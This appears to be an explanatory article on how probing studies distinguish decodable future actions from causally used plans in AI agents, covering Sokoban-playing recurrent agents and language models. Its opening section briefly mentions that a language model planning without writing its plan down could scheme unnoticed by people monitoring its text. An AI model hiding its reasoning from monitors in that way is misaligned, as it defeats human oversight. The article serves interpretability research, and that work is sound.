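# Decodable future actions and causally used plans: how to tell them apart in probing studies of AI agents

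## Why a network's next moves can be predicted without a plan inside it

Interpretability research tries to explain what goes on inside neural networks. One open question is whether an AI agent represents a sequence of future moves before it acts, and whether that sequence steers what it does. The answer is easy for a classical chess engine, because programmers wrote its search. Nobody writes a planner into a network that learns by trial and error, so researchers can study only its behaviour and the numbers inside it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that the question matters for safety, because a language model that plans without writing its plan down could scheme and people who monitor its text would not notice.

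Researchers can often use a probe, the usual tool for examining a network's internal numbers, to predict from those numbers at one moment what an agent will do many moves later. Such a prediction doesn't by itself show that the agent has a plan, because an agent's future moves often follow from its present situation whether or not anything inside it works them out in advance.

### Activations, probes and interventions

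A neural network turns an input (a game board, a piece of text) into an output (a move, a next word) through a series of layers. The numbers that these layers compute are the network's activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label they choose from a trained network's activations. Most probes are linear. The ones in Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, have one vector of weights per class, multiply each vector with the activations to get a score for that class, and pick the class with the highest score. A label is decodable if a probe predicts it from the activations better than a stated baseline.

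A probe's labels can describe an agent's future actions. Researchers run the agent through thousands of games, record its activations at every step, and after each game ends, label each step with what the agent later did. The labels come from the agent's behaviour, not from anything found inside the network. The probe is trained to predict these labels from the activations, and it can use any statistical link between the two.

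A probe only reads. To learn whether a network uses what a probe has found, researchers change the activations and watch what the network does. They have three main ways of doing so:

- **Removing content.** Hanna and Ameisen, for instance, break activations down into features, each of which should respond to a single concept, and set chosen features to zero.
- **Activation patching.** Researchers copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another and observe how the output changes.
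- **Adding a direction.** Researchers add a vector to the activations to push them towards some content. Bush and colleagues add the probe's own weight vector for the class they want.

### Sokoban and the DRC agent

Much of the work on plans inside agents uses one kind of network and one game, the puzzle Sokoban. The player moves up, down, left or right on a grid of floor and walls and pushes boxes by walking into them. Bush and colleagues use an 8 by 8 grid with four boxes, which must end up on four targets. The player cannot pull a box or push one into a wall or another box, so a box in a corner stays there. If that corner is not a target, the level can no longer be solved, though this may not become obvious until many moves later. Researchers like the game because of these irreversible pushes, which often make it a mistake to push the nearest box to the nearest target.

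*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the agent, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). It is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it neither an explicit model of how the game responds to moves nor a search procedure. It learns from rewards. In Sokoban, it gets 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, and it loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

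The core of the DRC is a stack of ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from each time step to the next. "Conv" stands for convolutional, meaning here that the memory has the shape of the board and information passes between neighbouring squares. In the agent that Bush and colleagues study, each of three layers keeps 32 memory values for each of the 64 squares, so a researcher can probe what the network stores for a single square. The stack runs three times on the same observation before the agent acts, and the top layer's output feeds back into the bottom layer between runs. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) count this as nine layers of sequential computation per move.

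This doesn't rule out a plan. The DRC behaves rather like a planner. For example, it solves more levels if it gets spare steps before its first move. In the blog post *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, Bush asks whether this behaviour is "merely the result of complex learned heuristics".

### The present state fixes the future moves

If the agent's policy π and the environment's rule T are both deterministic, every future action is a fixed function of the game's present state s. The policy picks the next action, π(s), from the present state. The rule produces the next state, T(s, π(s)), from the present state and that action. The policy then picks the following action, π(T(s, π(s))), and so on until the game ends.

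The agent does not need to evaluate that function ahead of time. It chooses each action from the current state when the time comes to act. But anyone who knew s, π and T could work out the whole sequence in advance.

Sokoban comes close to this ideal case. The agent sees the entire board, moves have no random element (only the time limit varies, between 115 and 120 steps), and Bush and colleagues' trained agent always takes the action with the highest score.

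Suppose that two different boards never produce the same activations. Then the activations contain, in some form, everything that follows from the board, including the agent's later moves. Any network that plays Sokoban well has to encode where the boxes and walls are. So a probe that predicts future moves may be decoding a plan, or it may be decoding the positions of the boxes and walls and relying on what it learned in its own training about how this agent tends to play similar boards. Every probing study of planning has to deal with this confound.

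Information theory states it more sharply. The mutual information I(A; Z) between the future actions A and the activations Z is the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about A. In symbols, I(A; Z) = H(A) − H(A | Z), where H(A) is the uncertainty before looking at Z and H(A | Z) is what remains afterwards. If a network computes Z from an input X and from nothing else, the data-processing inequality applies:

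I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X)

The activations hold no more information about the future than the input does, because processing cannot add information. Likewise, each layer holds no more of this information than the layer before it. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) contains a proof of this kind, in which each layer depends only on the one before it, so information about the original objects cannot increase from layer to layer.

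Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed that the inequality becomes an equality if BERT, a language model, never maps two sentences to the same activations. The activations then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence did, and no probe is needed to establish this. In the Sokoban case, if the board determines the agent's moves, then H(A | X) = 0 and the board already contains all the information about them, so a plan could not add any. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, therefore proposes that this kind of research on language models should instead aim to find out how the network represents, organises and perhaps uses information that was already in the input.

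Probes on activations often beat probes on the raw input because real probes are weak. A linear probe cannot trace a path through a maze, but if the network has already done some of that work, its activations may hold the result in a form that a linear probe can pick up. Pimentel and colleagues call this ease of extraction and admit that they do not know how to measure it. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt and colleagues (2021) treat it as what matters. They argue that a representation can be more useful than the input it came from because the network has done useful work to compute it, and that mutual information was therefore the wrong thing to estimate.

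That is a good defence of probes, but much weaker support for inferring a plan, because the network's useful work might have produced either a route or a summary of which boxes stand against which walls. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) faced this ambiguity in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, where they predicted upcoming actions from the inner states of DRC agents and of agents without any planning machinery. They suggested that the agents may store plans, or that their inner states may simply be easier to learn from than the raw board.

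### What memory and chance change

The DRC does not quite fit the picture above because it has a memory. Guez and colleagues define its policy as a function of the whole history of observations, so two visits to the same board can lead to different moves. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this happening in agents that walk in a circle back to an identical board while their internal state changes. The activations can therefore contain information about the future that the visible board lacks. The inequality still holds, but X must now stand for everything the agent has observed since the start of the level.

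A network can hold information about its next moves that the present board lacks, without holding a plan. For example, an agent might patrol a corridor by walking to one end, turning round and walking back. It contains only this rule and one remembered bit, its heading. When the agent is in the middle, the board does not show which way it is heading, so a probe that finds the bit will predict its next moves better than any possible predictor that sees only the present board.

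Future actions can also depend on chance. The DRC samples its actions from a probability distribution during training, and some environments are themselves random. Guez and colleagues also trained agents on a version of MiniPacman, a simplified Pac-Man, in which each ghost moves with probability 0.95 at every time step. The present then no longer determines the future, so H(A | X) is greater than zero and even the best probe will make errors. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) notes that "you cannot know about what has not been decided yet." Present activations therefore cannot contain the result of a future draw, and the bound still holds.

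The one exception would be a network that made a random draw early on, used it to choose between two equally good routes, and kept the choice in memory. Its activations would then contain information about the future that no input contained, and a probe that beat every input-based predictor would have found a stored choice. This exception does not apply to the DRC, because its random draw comes at the output, after the network has computed its activations, and the result gets back into the network only through the next observation.

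### A corridor and a row of even numbers

A probe can produce impressive results even on a very simple network, as a toy case shows. An agent stands on square 2 of a corridor, and its goal is on square 6. Its network computes two numbers, the direction of the goal (right) and the distance to it (4), and follows one rule: step towards the goal, and stop on reaching it.

We can train one probe for each upcoming move. The probe for the first move has to check whether the distance to the goal is at least 1, the probe for the second whether it is at least 2, and so on, which a linear probe can do. If the distance is large enough, the move is toward the goal; otherwise the agent stays put. For a goal four squares to the right, the probes will predict right, right, right, right, stay. Their predictions will be correct for every starting square and every goal in the corridor.

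But the network stores no sequence. It works out one step on square 2, then starts again on square 3, from a distance of 3. The list of four moves exists only in the probe outputs that the experimenter has put side by side.

Hanna and Ameisen apply this argument to language models. Suppose a model always outputs the same token (a word or piece of a word), or outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the coming tokens, though neither task requires planning. When the even-number model has just produced a 4, its activations must contain something equivalent to "4". The number three places later is always 10, so the probe can learn by itself to map 4 to 10. Hanna and Ameisen are criticizing earlier studies that probed a model's activations on a story prompt for features of the story to come and treated success as evidence of planning.

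Ordinary text is less regular than a row of even numbers, but it has a milder form of the same problem. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe the breadcrumbs hypothesis, which is that the features a model needs for the present word may already be the ones that would help most with later words. For example, a model processing a courtroom scene needs to represent the courtroom to choose its next word. A probe that detects this representation will do better than chance at predicting "judge" ten words later.

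### The opposite mistake

An agent can still have a plan even if the board alone predicts its moves. Suppose the agent in the corridor is instead a program that searches. It lists the squares it can reach in one step, then in two, and continues until it reaches the goal. Then it stores the route "right, right, right, right" and carries it out. This program has a plan if anything does. But it computed the plan from the board, as any sensible planner would, since the correct route depends on where the walls and the goal are. The direction and the distance therefore predict its moves exactly as well as they predicted the rule-follower's.

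The mistake is harder to spot in Sokoban, because a large network trained to predict the DRC's moves from the board alone may succeed by learning to plan. In the extreme case, the predictor is a copy of the agent, and its perfect score is no evidence about whether the original plans. Pimentel and colleagues similarly argued that researchers would learn about language from a perfect probe of BERT, but nothing about BERT's representations. A perfect predictor of Sokoban moves would show how the agent behaves without showing how it chooses its moves.

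The two corridor programs make the same moves on the original board, but we can tell them apart by changing the board or the searcher's stored route. If we wall off square 4 and open a detour around it, the rule-follower walks into the wall while the searcher takes the detour. If we instead leave the corridor alone and change the third move in the searcher's stored route from "right" to "left", the searcher turns back on its third step. We can't make the same change to the rule-follower because it has no stored third move.

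## What a study has to show before it can speak of a plan in use

The searcher in the corridor clearly has a plan, but it is rarely so clear whether a trained network has one. A network might follow a stored route without ever having compared it with another, or select a destination without selecting the steps in between. Researchers have proposed several definitions of planning, which disagree about such cases.

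Under a definition broad enough for most of this work, a plan is a represented sequence of future actions or of their effects on the environment. A network causally uses its plan if changing the represented content changes the network's behaviour in the way we would predict from the new content.

### Definitions for game-playing agents

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under the plans' influence. They mean planning at the moment of decision, not "background planning", in which an agent uses a model of its environment during training to learn better habits.

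Reinforcement-learning researchers usually also require an explicit world model that the agent uses to predict where its actions lead. MuZero, which runs a search algorithm over a learned model, is a standard example. That requirement would rule out the DRC by definition, so Bush and colleagues require only that the agent predict the consequences of its actions in some way. They note that this is close to how other fields use the word "planning". In classical AI, planning is a search for actions that lead from the present state to a goal, and the neuroscientists Mattar and Lengyel define it as selecting actions "in terms of the desirability of their outcomes".

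The definition leaves open how a network represents a plan. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues looked for a map that gives, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the next box will leave it, or "never" if that won't happen. They also trained linear probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only slightly better than probes on the raw board, and Bush and colleagues concluded that the agent does not plan by listing timed actions, though the result is evidence only against a list that a linear probe can read. The "sequence" of actions in a plan can therefore be represented as directions attached to squares, with the order left implicit.

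Taufeeque and colleagues separate having a plan from searching for one. For them a plan is simply a sequence of future actions. A network "causally represents" it if some simple model m, such as logistic regression, meets two conditions. The first is prediction:

a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k), on average over later times k > t

Here z_t is the network's current activations, s_k is a hypothetical later state of the game, and a_k is the agent's action in that state. So m must predict from the current activations what the agent would do if it reached s_k. The second condition is causality. If researchers modify z_t, the plan must change, and the agent's later actions must still match m's output for the modified activations.

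The prediction condition is weaker than it looks, because m also takes s_k as input. If the agent has no memory, s_k alone determines its action, so an m that ignored the activations could in principle pass by learning which action the agent takes in each state. Such an m fails the causality condition, since it never predicts that modifying z_t will change anything. In practice, Taufeeque and colleagues give their main probes much less than a full future state. These probes take the activations for one square and predict the direction in which the agent or a box will leave it.

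Search, in their terms, means generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. Two cases show how this differs from Bush and colleagues' definition:

- A programmer types a route into a robot's memory and the robot follows it. The robot has a causally represented plan, but it does not plan in Bush and colleagues' sense because it never evaluates anything.
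- A network keeps a single draft route and repairs it whenever it predicts that a wall will block the way. This network plans in Bush and colleagues' sense. It doesn't search in Taufeeque and colleagues' sense, because it never chooses between competing plans.

The second case matters for the DRC. Bush and colleagues think their agent's method closely resembles a search that runs forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude, with low confidence, that their agent does not search. Both groups say their agents represent and use plans, and at least part of their disagreement is over what "search" requires.

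### Definitions for language models

A language model's actions are the tokens it writes. Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans if it has a representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that the representation causes the model to output the word later than the next token. The second, backward planning, is that the representation also causes the model to write a context that the word fits.

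Their example of forward planning without backward planning is "The capital of Texas is Austin". If a model already represents "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and deleting this representation stops it from writing "Austin" later, then it is planning forward. But it would have written "is" whatever the capital, so there is no backward planning. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", by contrast, the model can only choose "an" over "a" for the right reason if the coming "accountant" already affects its choice.

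Under this definition, a single future word can count as a plan even with no steps leading up to it, though it is closer to a goal than to a plan in Taufeeque and colleagues' sense. The definition also excludes a kind of plan they would accept. Suppose an agent stores "turn left at the junction" but walks to the junction exactly as it would have without the instruction. If changing the instruction changes the turn, the stored turn is causally represented. But nothing the agent does before the junction depends on it, so the agent fails the backward condition.

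Other groups have tried to make the backward condition easier to measure. *What's the plan?* (2026) requires that the words in between raise the probability of the goal word. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) take a feature that promotes a future word and suppress it at an earlier position. The feature counts as planning if suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one token between that one and the future word, and removes the future word from the output.

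That test can give a false positive, since suppressing a feature might disrupt the sentence and change the words in between even if they weren't leading up to the later word. Nainani and colleagues guard against the worst cases by labeling a case "can't say" when the model writes nonsense after the suppression or when the supposed future word already appears in the prompt.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) study models that complete rhyming couplets. They call a position in the model a "causally active planning site" if replacing its activations with those from a run heading for a different rhyme substantially redirects the output towards that rhyme. This criterion is less strict in that the words before the rhyme don't have to adapt, but stricter in that the output has to move towards one particular alternative. Such a shift is better evidence about the content of a representation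 than the disappearance of a word.

### Three claims instead of one

Sion divides the question into three claims. A network has prospective content if it carries information about possible later states. It does prospective processing if it constructs, updates or transforms that information. The information guides choice if it helps cause the final action. Evidence for one claim does not establish another. Sion's own experiments, on choices between paths in a graph described in text, test only for content.

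The distinction between representing a route and being guided by it also applies to routes the agent never takes. A network might represent both ways round an obstacle and then pick one by habit, without being guided by its representation of the other. Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of a plan covers only what the agent is going to do. Discarded routes fall under their definition of search, which requires them.

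Sion's requirements for a claim about content alone are already demanding:

- a clearly defined target in the future;
- a measurement taken before the output;
- a signal that changes when researchers change the alternatives;
- controls for reconstructing the target from the prompt, the choice or the list of candidates;
- proof that the instrument can detect what it is looking for.

To claim that a network has a plan in use, researchers must show that a probe of its activations recovers more about the future than can be predicted from the visible state, and that changing the activations the probe reads changes the network's behaviour to match. Further claims about evaluation, search or backward planning each need their own evidence.

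### Why use matters

Philosophy offers an independent reason to require evidence of use. Functionalists hold that a mental state is a belief, a desire or an intention because of what causes it, how it affects other states, and what behaviour it produces (see Janet Levin's entry "Functionalism" in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*). In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that intentions control conduct, while ordinary desires only potentially influence it. On this account, a pattern that an outsider can translate into a route is not the agent's plan if the agent's processing doesn't use it. Similarly, a falling barometer lets us predict a storm but does not help cause it. One can accept this account of plans without accepting functionalism about consciousness, and Sion points out that a system could represent future consequences without any subjective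 experience.

### Five explanations of a successful probe

**The probe may compute the future actions itself.** Researchers usually guard against this by keeping the probe small. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds another safeguard, a decoder that predicts all the steps of a route at once, so that later predictions can't build on earlier ones. The paper correctly argues that a coherent route must then rest on information already in the activations, but that information need not be a route. The corridor probes, which also predicted each move separately, needed only a direction and a distance.

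The network encodes features of the state that correlate with what the agent usually does. If an agent nearly always pushes the nearest box first, a probe that finds the nearest box can predict the first push. For language models, this explanation is called the breadcrumbs hypothesis, which *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) cites as a reason to be cautious about claims of planning.

A study can show that a network uses some information without showing that the information is a plan. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses a network trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. When researchers edited the network's internal representation of the board, the moves it predicted shifted to those that were legal on the edited board. The network clearly used the representation they edited, but that representation was of the present position. Likewise, if an edit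 made a Sokoban agent represent a box one square to the left, the agent might well change its route even if its activations contained no plan.

**The network stores cached predictions.** The best-known kind is the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. It records how often an agent can expect to visit each state in future if it keeps to its present policy, with later visits counting for less. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) calls this the expected discounted future occupancy. In symbols, if visits count from the next state onwards:

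M(s, s′) = E[ 1(s₁ = s′) + γ·1(s₂ = s′) + γ²·1(s₃ = s′) + … ]

The agent starts in s and moves to s₁, s₂ and so on. The term 1(s₁ = s′) is 1 if the agent is in s′ after one move and 0 otherwise, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The agent learns M from experience by comparing expected visits with actual ones. To judge how good s is, it multiplies the expected occupancy of each state s′ by the reward there and adds up the results, so it doesn't have to simulate any route.

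A probe could nevertheless read a route out of the successor representation M. In a maze example in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent with the optimal policy has an occupancy of 1.0 for the next square on its path and 0.66 for a square further along. If the agent visits each square at most once, the square it reaches on move k has the value γ^(k−1), so sorting the squares by value recovers the path in order. *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments* (2019) describes such representations as "precompiled". It is debatable whether to call this planning, because the agent weighs predicted consequences but never assembles a sequence of actions.

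Moving the goal is a poor test for cached predictions, because the agent can combine its stored occupancies with the new rewards. Moving a wall is a better test because it changes how states follow one another. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) explains that such a change makes the stored occupancies out of date, so the agent has to learn them again.

Even this test is not conclusive when the agent is a large network. A DRC trained on 900,000 Sokoban levels can't rely on a separate table for each level. If it predicts occupancies, it must have learned a general function from boards to occupancies, and that function might immediately give the right answer for a board with a new wall. To rule this out, researchers need evidence about how the network computes the route.

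**A network may represent the future without using that representation.** Ma and Rui raise this possibility for rhyming couplets. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text, may carry the rhyme to the end of the first line, where a probe finds it, even though the model doesn't use it there. The same may be true of an agent that plays Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues' probe for the agent's own direction scored 72.3 out of 100 on F1, a measure lowered by both misses and false alarms, but edits based on the probe changed the agent's action as intended in only 7.1% of cases. Weak or clumsy edits could also explain that low rate.

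Most studies are meant to show that the network holds a plan and uses it, but this explanation, too, must be open to refutation.

The table gives a test for each explanation. A matched pair is two test situations that differ only in a feature that changes the right plan, with named shortcuts held constant. A control edit changes the activations by about as much as the edit being tested, but in a random or irrelevant direction.

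| Explanation | Result that counts against it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The probe works out the future | The same kind of probe does much worse on the board or prompt than on the activations | The activations present the state in a more convenient form |
| State features covary with habits | Across matched pairs, the probe's prediction switches with the right plan | The network computes the route but does not use it |
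| Cached predictions | The predicted route changes correctly as soon as a wall moves, with no further training | The network has learned a one-pass function from boards to routes |
| Nothing reads the representation | Editing the represented route changes behaviour to match, and control edits do not | The edit also changed how the network represents the board |
| The network holds and uses a plan | An edit changes the route that the probe reads, but behaviour stays the same | The network acts on a second copy of the plan stored elsewhere |

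These explanations can be true at the same time. A network might have a real plan for its boxes but produce its own moves from learned responses, and a single probe might pick up both. Results from different agents or different probes therefore don't together show that a plan is in use. The same probe has to beat the baseline and follow the right route across matched pairs, and the edit has to change the content that this probe reads.

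## Measuring how much of the future the visible state already reveals

A probe's score means little until we know how well we could predict the same moves without looking inside the network. If a probe predicts an agent's next move correctly 80% of the time, that is a good result for an agent that uses four moves equally often. But if the agent walks right 78% of the time because the goals in its levels tend to lie on the right, the probe adds almost nothing, since always guessing "right" would be nearly as accurate.

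### Chance, habits and untrained networks

The weakest baseline is uniform chance, which is 25% for four possible moves. A probe that beats it may have learned only which label is most common. Comparing the probe with a predictor that always gives that label, whatever the input, tests for this.

The two baselines are far apart in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues trained probes to choose among five labels for each square of the board, so uniform guessing would be right 20% of the time. But the published precision and recall figures imply that roughly 80% of squares have the label NEVER, which means the agent will not step on them again. A predictor that always answered NEVER would therefore be right about 80% of the time, and a researcher who compared a probe with uniform chance would credit the probe for accuracy that this constant answer also achieves.

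A probe that beats both baselines may still be relying on information in the input rather than anything the network learned. To check, researchers can train a probe on the activations of a network with the same architecture and inputs but random weights, which usually preserve much of the information in the input. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed for parts of speech in ELMo, a language model that computes a vector for each word in its context. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer correctly labeled 96.6% of words. The same kind of probe correctly labeled 96.3% when trained on an untrained network that received only ELMo's vectors for the individual words. The untrained network did almost as well because it preserved the identity of each word, which nearly determines its part of speech.

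An untrained Sokoban network would likewise pass along the positions of walls and boxes, and its convolutions would mix in information from neighbouring squares. For a fair comparison, researchers should feed it the boards from the trained agent's games. If it plays its own games, the labels also change, because they record what the player went on to do. Bush and colleagues probed their agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training, and found that the probes' scores improved mostly early on. But they probed each version on its own games, so the improvement could reflect both better activations and more predictable play.

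### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang were mainly worried that the probe might be large enough to learn the task from scratch. They proposed control tasks to measure this. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 parts of speech, so that "dog" might be labelled a preposition wherever it occurred. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to represent these labels, so the probe should have to memorise them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

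A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The probes did about equally well on the real labels, but the network could have got most of its score by memorising words. When Hewitt and Liang cut the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy fell to 80.6% on the random labels but dropped only 0.1 points on the real ones. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

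Pimentel and colleagues objected that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve control tasks by returning the label a word had in the training data, or the most common label if the word is new. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that probes' accuracy on control tasks' random labels dropped substantially when they read a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one, so this accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends weighing accuracy against the probe's complexity, since a researcher who looks at only one can easily game the result.

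Control tasks are nonetheless still in use. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as the baseline for a probe's performance and takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

Even if that is right about parts of speech, it doesn't help much with plans. A probe that predicts a Sokoban agent's route from the positions of the boxes is using a real regularity, so it would fail on random labels just as a probe that had found a plan would. Memorisation was not a serious worry for Bush and colleagues' smallest probes, because they have 160 parameters and their training data contain about 6.8 million labelled squares (106,600 board positions of 64 squares each).

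### Information that a network carries but does not need

A probe can also find information that is present in a network but irrelevant to what the network does. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with small language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept only the training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a model tell the three answers apart.

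Ravichander and colleagues then trained probes to read tense from the models' representations of other sentences, in which tense did vary. The probes were right 78% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer. Probes on models trained with the same number of ordinary pairs scored 80% to 83%, so tense was almost as easy to decode from models that had no use for it in training. The probes had not simply memorised verbs, because their training and test sentences used different ones.

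Much of the information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started ordinary models from random word vectors instead, the scores for tense fell to between 60% and 63%, still above 50%. In a further experiment with artificial data, models encoded a property well above chance even though it occurred only as random noise.

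Baselines measure only predictability, so even a strong one cannot show whether a Sokoban agent uses the information that a probe finds.

### Predictors that see only the state

To measure directly how much of the future the board or the prompt already reveals, researchers need a state-only baseline, which is a predictor trained on the same labels and games as the probe but given the board instead of the activations. None of the baselines discussed so far measures this directly.

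The usual baseline is a probe of the same kind as the one on the activations, but trained on the board. If both do equally well, the labels were easy to decode from the board, and the network's computation added nothing that the probe could use. If the activation probe does better, the network has at least put the relevant information into a form that is easier to decode.

Comparing probes of "equal capacity" can still be misleading. Two probes may have the same form and about the same number of parameters while one receives a single square as input and the other receives a summary of the whole board. A linear probe on raw input also predicts nearly everything poorly, so it is easy to beat.

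A stronger state-only predictor is a neural network trained to predict the agent's moves from the whole board. If the agent has a memory, the predictor's input should also include the earlier boards. Sion's baseline for language models also includes the model's eventual choice. A probe that beats such a predictor decodes information that is hard to learn from the state, even with many examples and a fair amount of computation.

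A large enough state-only predictor may itself learn to plan, so its matching the activation probe is not evidence that the agent has no plan. The best remedy is probably to report several state-only predictors of increasing depth. If a two-layer network trained on the board matches the probe, a few local features explain the probe's success. If only a ten-layer network matches it, the activations contain the result of a long computation, which may or may not be a planned route.

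### What Bush and colleagues' probes found

Bush and colleagues give each square two labels. The agent approach direction is how the agent will next step onto the square, and the box push direction is how the next box will leave it. Each label is UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT or NEVER, and it can change at every step. Once the agent has crossed a square, for example, the approach direction describes the agent's next visit, if there is one.

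They ran the trained agent for 3,000 episodes to collect training data and for another 1,000 episodes, on different levels, to collect test data. They recorded the activations at the end of each step and trained separate linear probes for each of the agent's three layers. A 1×1 probe reads the 32 activations at the square it is classifying and has 160 parameters (32 for each of five classes). A 3×3 probe also reads the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 parameters. They trained every probe five times from different starting points. The baseline probes have the same form but read the raw observation, which encodes each square as seven numbers showing whether it is a wall, an empty square, a box, the agent, a target, a box on a target or the agent on a target.

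Accuracy would be a bad measure here, since a predictor that always answers NEVER already does so well. Bush and colleagues used macro F1 instead. For a single class, precision P is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall R is the share of the true cases that it finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the five classes' F1 scores, so UP counts as much as NEVER despite being much rarer. If 80% of squares are NEVER, a predictor that always outputs NEVER gets an F1 of 0.89 for that class and 0 for the other four, which gives a macro F1 of 0.18.

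The table gives the averages of the class scores that Bush and colleagues published.

| Label | Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | 1×1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach direction | 3×3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction | 1×1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push direction | 3×3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

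The activation probes perform far better. Adding the neighbouring squares to their input helps little, and Bush and colleagues infer that the agent stores each label at the square it concerns. The researchers also tried a simpler label that records whether the agent will step on a square again, without the direction. The probes did only slightly better on it, so when they can identify a square as part of the agent's route, they can usually identify the direction too.

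In the blog post *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, Bush takes the comparison as evidence that the agent linearly represents the two labels. That conclusion is reasonable, so the probes probably did not compute the routes themselves. However, the comparison does not show that the labels are hard to compute from the board.

The 1×1 observation probe shows why. Its input is one square, which can be in only seven states, so it can give at most seven different outputs. It must treat every empty square on every board alike, whether the square lies in a busy corridor or a dead end. For both labels, the trained probe never predicted UP, DOWN or LEFT, so it scored zero on three of the five classes. Its macro F1 of 0.23 shows how little a single square reveals, but is almost no evidence of how much the whole board reveals.

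The activation probe also reads a single position, but the activations there have passed through several rounds of convolution, each adding information from neighbouring squares. The DRC also has a shortcut that pools information from the entire board and sends it back to every square. The comparison is therefore between a probe given one square and a probe given a processed summary of all 64.

The observation probe's score roughly doubles when the patch it sees grows from 1×1 to 3×3. Bush and colleagues also tried 5×5 and 7×7 patches, and again the observation probes gained much more than the activation probes. But these probes are still linear. They add up a separate contribution from each square, so a wall on one side of a box can't change how a target on the other side affects the prediction. Such combinations are central to Sokoban, where an agent can push a box right only if it can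 stand on the box's left.

A network with two or three convolutional layers could learn many of these combinations from the board without forming a route. Until someone reports how well such a network predicts the two labels, we don't know how much of the gap between 0.23 and 0.86 comes from a plan and how much from features like "a box with free squares on both sides".

When Bush and colleagues probed for the agent's action one to ten steps ahead, both kinds of probe had access to the whole board, and the activation probes did only slightly better. This hints that giving both kinds the whole board might close the gap for the two square labels, but it doesn't show that, because the labels were different. It does show that the size of such gaps can't be taken for granted. Bush and colleagues don't rest their case on the probes alone, since they also edit what the probes found.

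### A language model on a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* uses a much weaker baseline. The agent is GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. It has to reach a goal on a grid of 7×7 to 15×15 squares, some of which are walls. The prompt contains the whole grid as text, and the model has to respond with one move, either up, down, left or right.

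The researchers recorded activations just before the model began its written reasoning and just after it finished. They trained a decoder on 3,000 routes to predict up to ten of the agent's moves at once, and tested it on 300 others. Their measure, prefix accuracy, is the share of routes for which the decoder gets all of the first N moves right. They compared it with random guessing among four moves, which succeeds with probability 0.25^N.

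The best decoder using activations from after the reasoning predicted the first move correctly 66.49% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. For five moves, the best accuracy was 7.3%, using activations from before the reasoning. Chance is 0.1%, so the decoder looks about 75 times better than guessing.

But a competent agent doesn't choose evenly among four moves. If the goal is below and to the right on an open grid, every shortest route uses only moves down and right. If only two moves ever make sense, guessing between them gets five in a row right with probability 0.5^5, or 3.1%. The decoder's 7.3% is then a little over twice the baseline.

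Even that may be too generous, because agents on grids often keep going in the same direction. Before the reasoning, the same decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time. Suppose it used its first-move prediction for all five moves, and suppose the agent continues in the same direction after 65% of its moves (an invented figure). If these events are independent, the decoder gets all five moves right with probability 0.415 × 0.65^4, or 7.4%. So a decoder that predicts only the first move, with 41.5% accuracy, could match the published result.

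The same paper reports that the model's activations contain the information such a decoder would need. Other probes located the agent and the goal with an average error of less than two squares, and estimated the length of the shortest route to within about three steps. As in the corridor, a direction and a distance may have been enough to predict the agent's future actions.

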